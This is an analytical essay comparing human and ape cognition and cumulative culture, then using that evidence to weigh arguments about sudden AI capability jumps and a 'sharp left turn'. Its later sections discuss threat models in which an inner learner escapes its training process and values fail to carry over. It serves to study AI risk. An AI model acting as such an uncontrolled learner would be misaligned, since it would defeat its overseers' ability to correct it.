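*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares two explanations of human ability. The first is that humans simply have more general intelligence, in which case young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every sort of problem. The second, which the researchers favoured, is the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other, and use those skills to acquire most of their other abilities as they grow up. If so, there should be an age at which children are no better than apes at problems involving objects but already well ahead at social ones.

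The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from starting school. Each subject did sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The table shows the share of correct responses for each half of the test battery and for some individual tasks.

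| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after a hidden move | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Tracking a reward after its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Comparing quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Inferring where food is from a noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Pulling in a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
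| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a person's cues to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Grasping what a person was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The main result fits the cultural hypothesis very well, but the tie on physical tasks depends heavily on a single trial in which each subject could use a stick. Without that trial, the children's average on the causality tasks rises from 65% to 80%, while the chimpanzees' falls from 66% to 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this pattern. They allow that the special human skill could be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, though they suspect it evolved first for understanding people.

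The children's lead on the social tests also depends partly on one measure, social learning, which consisted of three problems that a person first showed the subject how to solve. Without that measure, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still large. The lead is greatest in social learning, the skill that lets a child take over what others know.

Age complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, while the children were toddlers whose brains had years left to grow. A toddler who ties with a nearly grown chimpanzee may well be on the way to greater general intelligence, even without much teaching. So the tie shows that humans are not yet better with objects at two and a half, but it doesn't show whether their later advantage comes from culture or from a brain that takes longer to mature.

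Other critics doubted that the test was fair. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in a 2008 letter to *Science* that the apes, unlike the children, had to deal with a tester of another species. The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) complained that the experimenters spoke to the children when they could easily have stayed silent. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that a human partner put apes at a disadvantage, and the children were shyer than the apes around new people and objects. But the researchers also mention that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Since dogs are no closer than chimpanzees to human technological ability, the social score must partly reflect how used an animal is to humans.

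Later studies with the battery support the same conclusion. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues compared apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with a few that people had raised in an environment rich in human communication. The human-raised apes did better, especially at communicating, and scored much like the two-and-a-half-year-olds in the original study. Rearing therefore probably explains part of the gap, but there were too few human-raised apes to tell how much. In 2012 Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the great apes on most tasks even though their brains are much smaller. Either brain size matters less than people assume, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the advantages of a bigger brain.

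### A puzzle box with three stages

Herrmann's subjects worked alone with a tester. In their 2012 study, *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle to whole groups, so that one member's discovery could spread to the rest. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the monkeys and apes, and bigger and better stickers for the children.

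After 30 hours with the box, only 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and 4 more had reached the middle one. The researchers also trained one female in each of four other groups to solve all three stages in front of her companions, but this helped very little. None of the capuchin monkeys reached the last stage in 53 hours. Among the 35 children, who were three and four years old, 15 reached the last stage within two and a half hours.

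Dean and colleagues then tested eight proposed explanations against the behaviour they had recorded. They found no support for four of these, which attributed the animals' failure to theft of rewards, monopolies by dominant individuals, indifference to low-ranking inventors, or contentment with the first solution that worked. As evidence against the last, whenever the chimpanzees used stalks to fish food out through the smell holes, they were trying for the best food available. Help and copying did predict success. The researchers saw children teach each other 23 times, always with words such as "push that button there", and give away stickers 215 times. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin give food away voluntarily. Children got further if they received more teaching (a correlation of 0.60), received more gifts (0.54) or copied more (0.41). All 15 who reached the last stage had at least one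 of these advantages.

Such correlations don't show that any child needed the help. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), including Dean and Kendal, therefore gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine of them reached the last stage, compared with 15 of the children in groups, but the difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer at the first stage, which 27 of the children in groups solved, compared with 16 of those on their own. The original experiment may therefore have measured how much other children encourage a child to try, as well as what they can teach.

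The follow-up weakens the claim that teaching and copying were necessary, but it also somewhat supports the rival idea that human individuals are better at solving problems. Working alone, a quarter of these four-year-olds did in 20 minutes what only one of the chimpanzees had done in 30 hours of shared access. However, culture had given the children a head start, because they had grown up among buttons and dials and an adult had told them that the stickers got better.

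### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn from a demonstrator

Researchers disagree about what counts as cumulative culture. Some require only that a group's technique improves as individuals pass it on. Others, following the stricter definition used for stone tools, also require a result that no individual could have reached alone. Several animals meet the looser definition. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* (2026) describes a review of 50 years of potato washing by Japanese macaques, in which researchers credited the monkeys with cumulative culture "at least in a simple form". Bighorn sheep may also qualify. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025), herds that people moved to new land did not migrate at first, but over decades they travelled further each spring and got better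 at finding fresh grass.

Many researchers thought only humans met the stricter definition. Claudio Tennie and others argue that apes copy where to act and what to act on, but work out the technique for themselves. They call the range of techniques that members of a species can invent alone the "zone of latent solutions". Two experiments published in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn something outside this zone.

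van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, built a kind of vending machine for two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer close, and then received peanuts. For three months the machines stood in the enclosures with about 75 balls around each. None of the 66 chimpanzees worked out how to use one, though both groups broke off a lid and ate the stock. The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Over two months 14 more learned. Each of them had been close by for at least nine successful attempts, and chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. It was still hard going: a chimpanzee named Renate was present for 406 successes and never got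 the peanuts herself.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in an animal with about a million neurons. Their bees had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before they could push a red tab and reach sugar water. No bee in three colonies opened the box on its own, despite having access to it for 36 to 72 hours. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward behind the blue tab. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging beside a demonstrator.

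Simple learning may be enough to explain the bees' success. All five successful bees had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and none of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately succeeded. A bee that follows close behind a squeezing partner makes nearly the same movement and then finds sugar, so it need not understand or deliberately imitate anything. Van Leeuwen and colleagues likewise leave open whether their chimpanzees copied the technique or picked up smaller hints about where the ball went. Chimpanzees' ability to learn from demonstrations also has limits. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn to make and use sharp stone flakes.

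These experiments make it hard to defend the common claim that only humans can learn from others what they would not have found alone. Three months is too short to show that an animal would never find a solution by itself, and Bridges and colleagues cannot rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box. Humans also trained the first demonstrators in both experiments, and none of the animals added a third step to the bees' box or found a better technique for the chimpanzees' machine. People still seem special in that they do this repeatedly, using each invention as the starting point for the next. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* adds that animals usually refine a single method, whereas many human inventions combine different physical effects.

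Research since then has not closed that gap, but it has moved the debate further from the idea that chimpanzees lack a single ability. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025) says that humans differ from other primates mainly in copying mechanism and in scale, meaning how often and how fast new behaviour arises and spreads. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) extends the sceptics' argument to our own ancestors and maintains that early hominins could have reinvented their stone tools individually.

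### People without the knowledge they needed

The opposite test is to look at humans who lack inherited knowledge. Nobody can set this up deliberately, but stranded explorers have come close to it. In 1861 Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people, who lived well there, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. After Burke fell out with their hosts, the men gathered and ground nardoo for themselves, and Wills recorded in his journal that he kept getting weaker however much he ate. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the traditional preparation seems to have reduced the danger. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

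The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses such cases to argue that intelligence alone does not keep people alive, even in places where other humans have lived for thousands of years. He has a point, since the explorers could not have worked out the missing step from the taste of nardoo. But they were exhausted and had only weeks to learn what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations. Captive-born chimpanzees also struggle after release into a forest, and that does not show that they lack intelligence.

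Some stranded people do learn fast. Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiat seamstress whom missionaries had raised in town, joined four men on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, in 1921. Three of the men disappeared while going for help, and the fourth died of scurvy. She taught herself to trap foxes and shoot seals, and survived until a ship came in 1923. But she learned with a rifle and steel traps she could not have invented, so her case does not show what an unaided human could do.

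Henrich's best-known case concerns a whole population. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a few thousand people there. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much smaller toolkit than mainlanders. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, and both disappear from the archaeological record in the last 4,000 years or so. Henrich explained this in 2004 with a model in which *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The typical copier falls short by an amount α, while luck and insight scatter the results by an amount β. Average skill then changes in each generation by

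Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows only if the population is large enough for at least one learner to surpass the master. The required size depends on α, how far the typical learner falls short of the master, and β, how much learners' results vary. If α is eight times β, the population must be about 1,670 people. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, it must be about 4,550. An isolated population could therefore lose its harder skills while keeping the easier ones.

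Many archaeologists reject this account of Tasmania. They argue that seals and shellfish gave more food for the effort than fish did, and that people had used bone points to make warm clothing, which they needed less once the Ice Age ended. Tasmanians also seem to have started using canoes to visit offshore islands during the period of supposed decline. Some of the tools listed as lost had probably never reached Tasmania. These objections make Tasmania weak evidence that small groups forget skills.

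Even without Tasmania, the equation shows how a small change could have large effects. If people copy or teach a little better, α falls slightly, and the right-hand side can switch from negative to positive. Skills that used to decay would then build up without limit. Laboratory experiments support parts of the model. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, groups of volunteers accumulate improvements more readily when they can teach or talk and when the group is larger, and they can do it without understanding why an improvement works.

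### From living species to the original change

Exposure to human culture is not enough to give an ape a human mind. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald for nine months. At first Gua did better than Donald at many tasks, but she never learned to speak, while Donald began to imitate her food calls. A child's ability to learn so much from other people must therefore depend partly on human genes, and the puzzle-box experiments suggest that a readiness to copy, teach and share is a large part of that ability.

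It is much harder to infer from these results what caused the original change. Chimpanzees are not our ancestors, and their lineage has been evolving for as long as ours since the split. Herrmann and colleagues treat a toddler's skill with objects as roughly that of the common ancestor, but the ancestor may have been less skilled than both of its descendants. They also suggest that humans' special social skills appeared after early *Homo erectus*, whose brain growth in childhood was more like a chimpanzee's. That is a guess based on skulls and tools, because tests of living animals can't show when an ability evolved.

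The order of events also matters, but tests of living toddlers and chimpanzees can't reveal it. Better copying may have come first and made large brains useful enough to evolve, or large brains may have made better copying possible. Either history would lead to the same test results today, and every other species that lived through the change is extinct.

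## Rival explanations of the jump: better reasoning or accumulating culture

Everyone in this debate accepts that humans pulled far ahead of other animals, but they disagree about why. For an AI developer, the cause matters more than the speed, because the cause may or may not be present in AI training. If a small change to the brain made reasoning general, a small change to an AI system might do the same. If instead the brain changed little and knowledge began to accumulate across generations, developers need to know whether AI has a similar source of learning that nobody has used yet.

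### A way of thinking that happened to be general

Soares argues that natural selection was able to produce general intelligence without foresight because good habits of reasoning carry over from one field to the next. He adds that a species can do impressive things without reasoning very well. Humans beat chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills, yet are still not very rational by any absolute standard. As evidence of a sharp break, he notes that humans with machines far outdo every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

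Those records are weak evidence about what caused the jump. People set nearly all of them in the last 250 years, with brains much like those of their distant ancestors, so the records fit accumulated knowledge at least as well as better reasoning. Soares mentions that critics credit culture instead, but he doesn't answer their objection.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, and that the same brains could also handle everything needed to build a nuclear plant. He allowed that people also had to invent mental techniques such as writing and science, but said these could spread very quickly because they needed no new brain parts.

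His main evidence is that selection can add only a few genes in a short time. If humans gained so many new fields of competence from so few genetic changes, some compact modification to a chimpanzee-like brain must open them all at once. An AI developer could come across a similar modification. The previous system might then have 95% of the new system's technology but less than 10% of its effect on the world, as chimpanzees do compared with humans.

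Yudkowsky's evidence shows that a small biological difference can have very wide effects, but the involvement of few genes does not establish that the difference was a compact improvement in reasoning. A compact change that made apes better at copying one another would also lead to advances in many fields, though more slowly, as their descendants accumulated knowledge.

### A change in what selection rewarded

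In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued instead that chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection barely favored being good at it. Chimpanzees' lives depend little on designing tools, doing science or building up a culture. So there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all three, but selection would have favored those changes only weakly.

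Selection could also miss a valuable ability because it favours what helps an individual's descendants now, even if some other trait would let the species take over the world a thousand generations later. Christiano adds that intelligence helps groups of humans far more than it helps the individual who has it, and that someone who passes on knowledge may gain almost nothing from doing so. Once conditions changed and these skills began to benefit the individuals who had them, selection could quickly start to improve them.

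Christiano concludes that an optimizer makes steady progress on whatever it is improving, while everything else can change suddenly. Evolution steadily improved fitness, but usefulness for building rockets jumped. AI companies try to make their systems useful all along, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. In his view, a smooth rise can still be fast. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and even the four-year doubling would be far faster growth than any in history.

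If Christiano is right, the claim that the optimizer did not change is wrong in the sense that matters, because selection began to favor abilities it had barely favored before. Fossil evidence that brain growth sped up in later species fits this, though a better diet could also have caused the speedup.

Yudkowsky agrees that generality should rise along a somewhat different curve when engineers aim at it, since natural selection never optimized for it. But he objects that Christiano never says what the new curve looks like, and assumes it must be smooth once the human example is set aside. He argues that whatever selection was optimizing for, it produced a small change in the design of minds that had enormous effects, and AI researchers could make the same change.

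Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He put a 50% probability on the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% on the claim that humans will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AIs. A commenter on the essay thought 50% was too low because humans did evolve, so such changes almost certainly existed. The commenter thought the real question was whether researchers would overlook them too.

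Ngo thinks AI researchers might miss an important insight for years. Many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple ones. He also doubts that anyone looking at chimpanzees, without having seen culture elsewhere, would have predicted how much it could do for them. A late discovery might also have a bigger effect than an early one. If new ideas multiply the value of computing power, researchers who find an insight ten years late will have far more computing power to apply it to.

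Another difficulty is that developers who want a useful system can still train it on whatever they can measure, hoping that the skills carry over to what they can't. Ngo points out that training would then resemble natural selection in the same respect that Christiano thinks separates them. Christiano answers that this does happen within single training runs, but that the AI industry as a whole notices and corrects for it. His answer is plausible as long as people can tell which abilities matter.

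### Death and the loss of learning

Quintin Pope agrees with Christiano that the human case had a special cause, which he identifies more exactly as the cultural transmission of learning. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that in an ordinary animal species, nearly everything a generation learns disappears when its members die, and only selection on genes carries anything forward. In humans, culture passes on some of the learning, so each generation begins with better material to learn from than the last one had.

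Brains learn so much faster than genes change that even a small leak between generations would transform the rate of progress. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates.

If only 1 in 10,000 of these leaves a lasting contribution to culture, each generation adds about 126,000 lasting contributions, compared with one step of natural selection. Pope rounds this ratio and concludes that culture advances 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

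The calculation assumes that one brain update carries about as much information as one generation of selection. Pope regards this assumption as cautious because he thinks a brain update probably accumulates information better. But in a single generation, selection tests every member of a population and changes how common genetic variants are at many places in the genome.

Older estimates can be used to check Pope's claim that culture runs 100,000 times faster than genetic change. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer concluded from memory experiments that people retain roughly two bits per second, or about one bit for each of Pope's updates. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated the rate for selection at about 0.3 bits per generation. The physicist David MacKay later argued that sexual reproduction could raise that rate to about the square root of the genome's size, or some 10,000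 bits for a genome with 100 million useful positions. Culture is about 400,000 times faster than genetic change using Kimura's figure and about 13 times faster using MacKay's. Both results support Pope's conclusion that culture is faster, but the factor of 100,000 could be several thousand times too high.

The fraction that persists is a bigger problem. Most of what children learn from their elders is old knowledge. Passing it on maintains a culture without advancing it, so Pope's 1 in 10,000 has to count only new knowledge that lasts. The handaxe changed very little for over a million years, or more than 40,000 generations. If each of those generations had added 126,000 updates' worth of lasting improvements, we would expect to see some of them in the stone tools. Many improvements may have concerned plants, animal tracks or stories, which leave no trace. Still, the fraction was probably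 close to zero for most of that time. Pope's calculation shows what happens once the fraction is large enough, but we still need to explain why it rose.

Pope believes that individual brains improved smoothly as they grew or became more efficient. In his view, the improvement made little difference to what the species could do until culture emerged, and a huge difference after that. This account agrees with the neuron counts, and with the experiments in which small children copied and taught much more than apes did.

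### Is there an unused reserve in AI training?

According to Pope, AI developers have already escaped the bottleneck that held animals back. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and they keep its weights. They don't start millions of small learners, let each take billions of steps, make one adjustment to the design and then delete them all. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another. One method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one, but a later study removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

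Developers do train each new model from scratch, which looks a little like death erasing what a generation learned. Pope answers that the waste is small because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last. If each model uses three times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used half as much as the newest one (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on), so recovering all their training would add 50% to the newest model's total. With a tenfold increase each time, it would add only 11%. Both figures are far below the factor of a billion that Pope thinks human brains had in reserve.

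This reasoning counts only training. A deployed model can also use what someone told it earlier in a conversation, but that learning normally disappears when the conversation ends. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who replied to Pope, points out that if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new chat, the model no longer has that information, while a human would remember it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that current AI learning is very inefficient, and he doubts Pope's claim that AI has no reserve comparable to the human one. But nobody knows how much AI would improve if many copies of a model could keep and combine what they learn.

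Pope illustrates his position with an imaginary car company, EVO-Inc. Someone warns that better cars may start exploding, because EVO-Inc.'s cars sometimes did. An investigation finds that insane space clowns run the company and fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can avoid the problem by not fitting landmines, and should not infer that better cars tend to explode.

Pope says a developer could repeat the human jump for the same reasons only by building an obvious inner learner whose training signals contain nothing about human values, giving it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that these conditions are much stricter than necessary, because an inner learner could get out of control by being better than the outer process at the things that matter, even if it isn't a billion times more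 powerful. Pope replies that he listed the conditions for repeating the human case, and that other causes could still produce other disasters. That answer is fair, but it limits his argument, since the people who worry about a sharp left turn mostly don't care whether it has the same cause as the human jump.

He accepts two other routes to very fast progress. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they could seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave room for experiments along the way. He also expects existing alignment methods to survive mostly intact. When he compared eight of them with eleven recent advances in capability, he could not think of a pair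 that would interfere catastrophically. He has not tested these 88 combinations, and he urges researchers to do so.

Pope considers the data route the riskier of the two, because a model gets more of its values from its training data than from its architecture. Mowshowitz thinks Pope underrates the research route. Many copies of a system that could do a human researcher's work at machine speed might speed up progress by several orders of magnitude, even if earlier training left no untapped capability.

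### Why had no other species done it?

Kulveit mainly objects to Pope's biology. Animals pass things to their offspring in many ways besides genes. Young animals copy their parents, mothers affect their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of the monkey cortex, and Kulveit takes them as a sign that monkeys could copy a good deal. If the means of passing on learning were so old and widespread, it seems odd that animals had not already used them to gain a vast benefit.

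A commenter answered that most of these channels are far too weak to compare with speech. A dam changes the next beaver's surroundings but carries no instructions for building a better one. Mirror neurons are also a weak example, since neuroscientists still argue about what they do and macaques rarely imitate new actions. But Kulveit's argument doesn't depend on every example he lists. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, a review of social learning in other species, describes how reliance on social learning should favour genes for larger brains and longer childhoods, which in turn allow more learning. If many species had at least the beginnings of this loop, Pope still has to explain why it went so much further in only one of them.

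Kulveit proposes that humans may already have had the capacity to copy, and that they then found something worth copying. He imagines a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits lets an ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. A species could be well able to pass the string on but get no benefit until someone discovered it. Progress would then be very sudden.

Taken literally, Kulveit's example makes the discovery too rare. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ strings of 128 bits. If 100,000 hominids in each of 100,000 generations had tried one string each, they would have made 10¹⁰ attempts, enough to find a string of about 33 bits. The real discovery that started culture must have been much easier to make, or have come in stages that were each useful. Kulveit uses the example only to show that a rare discovery and a wider channel would produce different histories. He is right,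 but the archaeological record is too sparse for us to tell which happened.

He also warns against inferring the cause of the change from the traits humans have now. People bred much of dogs' loyalty into them after dogs became pets, so their loyalty today doesn't explain why they became pets. In the same way, thousands of generations of living with culture may have given children their talent for copying, so the puzzle-box experiments can't show that better copying started the process.

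### Models of brains and culture growing together

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues modelled this feedback mathematically and in computer simulations. Their simulated individuals learn by themselves or from others, and need brain capacity to hold what they learn. Larger brains have drawbacks, so they spread only if the knowledge they hold improves survival or reproduction enough to outweigh those drawbacks. When there is a lot to learn from others, selection favours bigger brains and longer childhoods, and the bigger brains can hold more for the next generation to learn.

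Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the feedback leads to a self-reinforcing take-off like the human one only under a narrow range of conditions, including accurate copying. This helps with Kulveit's puzzle, because a species can benefit from social learning for millions of years without meeting those conditions.

If brains gradually got better at copying skills, the effects could still be abrupt, because small gains in accuracy can make a skill last much longer. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the chain of people who know it is 1/(1 − *p*) people long on average. That comes to 10 people when *p* is 90%, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland in which better copying also makes culture disproportionately more useful.

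Cultural transmission also has a true threshold. Let *R* be the average number of new people who learn a skill from each person who has it. The skill spreads if *R* stays above 1 and dies out if *R* stays below 1. Kulveit regards cultural knowledge crossing this threshold as the most important event since life began. But growth just above the threshold is slow. At *R* = 1.02, the number of people with the skill takes 35 generations, or nearly 900 years, to double. That is quick compared with the 20,000 years or more that a useful mutation takes to spread, but it still leaves an observer plenty of time to notice.

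*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) explores a similar feedback by computer. In its model, almost any skill can drive the process if it demands a good brain, requires accurate copying and helps people reproduce, so a single lucky discovery looks less necessary. Toolmaking, hunting and courtship could all have contributed.

These models show that culture can drive brain growth, but not that it did so in our ancestors. They make it hard to choose between better reasoning and accumulating culture as the cause of the jump, because each increases selection for the other. They also support Christiano's claim that the rewards for intelligence changed.

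### What transmission leaves out

Byrnes accepts much of Pope's case against comparing AI training with evolution, but thinks Pope describes only one part of how humans advance. Byrnes argues that progress takes three things: people come up with ideas and pass them on, select the ones that are true or useful, and build on those without any fixed limit. Language models already take in and pass on information on a human scale. If they also learned to select and build on ideas by themselves, Byrnes expects they could go far beyond what humans know.

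He asks readers to picture mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. They can judge whether an idea is plausible and coherent, and this judgment itself improves with practice. The program AlphaZero also learned chess without human examples, but the rules of chess determined who had won. Economics, military strategy and running a company have no comparable rules for determining success.

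Pope and Byrnes disagree about how much a system can learn in such fields. Pope says that a system can teach itself only where it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it. It can then generate many attempts, score them and train on the best. In most fields the scores eventually stop tracking real quality, so the system needs new data from the world. Byrnes agrees that evidence is necessary, but says that judgment drives and directs the learning. Scientists use judgment to choose which experiments to run, and some learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement. The number of new datasets an AI has collected would therefore be a poor measure of how far it had gone beyond human knowledge.

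Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available AI models did not yet combine all three parts to any significant degree. They could evaluate an idea within a conversation, but doing so did not permanently change the models. He noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, and joked that he had not checked the news for several hours.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step. Byrnes had argued that proof checkers gave machines perfect judgment in formal mathematics, so the models' success without one suggests that their own judgment had improved.

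The contest did not test whether the models could keep building on their own results. Its problems were separate and already had solutions, and solving one did not change a model's permanent knowledge. Developers have let chatbots save notes between conversations, which carries some knowledge forward without changing the weights.

Byrnes expects a further AI advance to supply the missing parts in every field at once, since human judgment works in every field. He thinks this will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He also doesn't see the human jump as a one-time release of stored-up potential. People are still repeating the loop of inventing, selecting and building, and he expects the next 100,000 years to bring even stranger changes than the last 100,000. If he is right, the loop could continue without a reserve of potential, so Pope's argument that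 AI has no comparable reserve is only somewhat reassuring.

### How much can one jump prove?

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether the human example is evidence at all. Mowshowitz imagines a world where civilization took millions of years of steady improvement and people consciously tried to maximize their fitness. He argues that everyone would surely be less worried about AI in that world, so the history that did happen should make them more worried. Pope replies that such a world would contradict nearly everything he believes about how optimizers work. He thinks that, given how selection and culture operate, the human jump was almost bound to happen, whether or not there is a general tendency towards such jumps.

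Bayes's rule makes the disagreement precise. Let *G* be the hypothesis that some general cause, which would also act in AI training, produces sudden jumps. Let *E* be the observation that humans made one. Then

odds of *G* after seeing *E* = odds of *G* before × P(*E* given *G*) / P(*E* given not-*G*).

The table starts with a 20% probability for *G*. The assumed probability of the human jump is 99% given a general cause, 99% given only a cause peculiar to evolution, such as Pope's bottleneck, and 5% given neither. Only the initial probability of the evolution-specific cause differs from row to row.

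| Confidence in an evolution-specific cause | P(*E* given not-*G*) | Factor by which the odds of *G* rise | Probability of *G* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19.8 | 83% |
| 20% | 24% | 4.2 | 51% |
| 60% | 61% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 100% | 99% | 1.0 | 20% |

Pope's account fits the bottom row, where the human jump is no evidence for or against *G*. Soares's argument depends on assumptions near the top row. A reader who finds Pope's account likely but takes Kulveit's doubts seriously might choose the third row, where the jump is weak evidence for a general cause. Under those assumptions, the jump also raises confidence in the evolution-specific cause from 60% to 86%, since both explanations predict it.

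Christiano had briefly made a similar point in 2018 about how far the evidence can shift the odds. If his story has a prior probability *s*, and would have produced the jump by itself, then P(*E* given not-*G*) is at least *s*, so the odds of *G* can rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*. If *s* is one half, the odds can at most double. Yudkowsky accepts the form of the argument but thinks that specific stories invented to explain away an awkward case usually deserve a low prior. With a prior of 5%, the odds could rise by a factor of up to 20.

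Mowshowitz nearly concedes the point in the bottom row. He agrees that if evolution was bound to produce the jump anyway, people should stop citing it and argue about the mechanisms directly. But he thinks most people would never have taken those mechanisms seriously without the human example. On EVO-Inc., he says that if the maker of the world's best cars really had used landmines as hubcaps, he would trust other carmakers less. Pope sees no such connection between evolution and AI companies, because the causes that shaped evolution have little to do with the decisions AI companies make.

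## Birth records and behaviour: did the pursuit of fitness fail to carry over?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the human jump in intelligence, however it came about, left people with little interest in the fitness that natural selection had shaped them for. Their critics answer that a species of 8 billion can hardly have failed at reproduction. The dispute mixes three questions: whether people want fitness as such, whether they behave nearly as they would if they did, and whether the species has multiplied. The species has clearly multiplied, but birth records are mainly evidence about behaviour, and other evidence is needed to show what people want.

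### Births and survivors

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if the birth rates of a single year applied throughout her life. In its 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects*, the United Nations put the world rate at about 2.3, down from about 5 in the early 1960s. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low child mortality replaces itself. The table compares some of the UN's national estimates for 2024 with figures that anthropologists collected among peoples who used little or no birth control.

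| Population | Births per woman |
|---|---|
| Hutterites, North America, around 1950 | 10 |
| Ache foragers, Paraguay, before settlement | 8 |
| Hadza foragers, Tanzania, 1980s | 6.2 |
| Chad | 6 |
| Ju/'hoansi foragers, Botswana, 1960s | 4.7 |
| World | 2.3 |
| India | 2.0 |
| United States | 1.6 |
| China | 1.0 |
| South Korea | 0.7 |

The Hutterites, a Christian farming people who hold their property in common, grew from 443 people in 1880 to more than 8,500 in 1950, doubling about every 16 years. They rejected birth control at the time and had plenty of food and some modern medicine, so they show how fast a human population can grow when almost nothing limits births. By comparison, the rest of the modern world isn't close to maximizing reproduction.

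The comparison with foragers is less simple, because so many of their children died. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated in 2007 that only about 57% of forager children lived to 15. The human population also barely grew over most of prehistory, so the average woman must have had only about two children who went on to have children themselves. Women today average 2.3 births and nearly all the babies survive, so the number of survivors has hardly changed. But an American with two children could raise many more, whereas a forager who gave birth five or six times was probably already close to the most she could raise.

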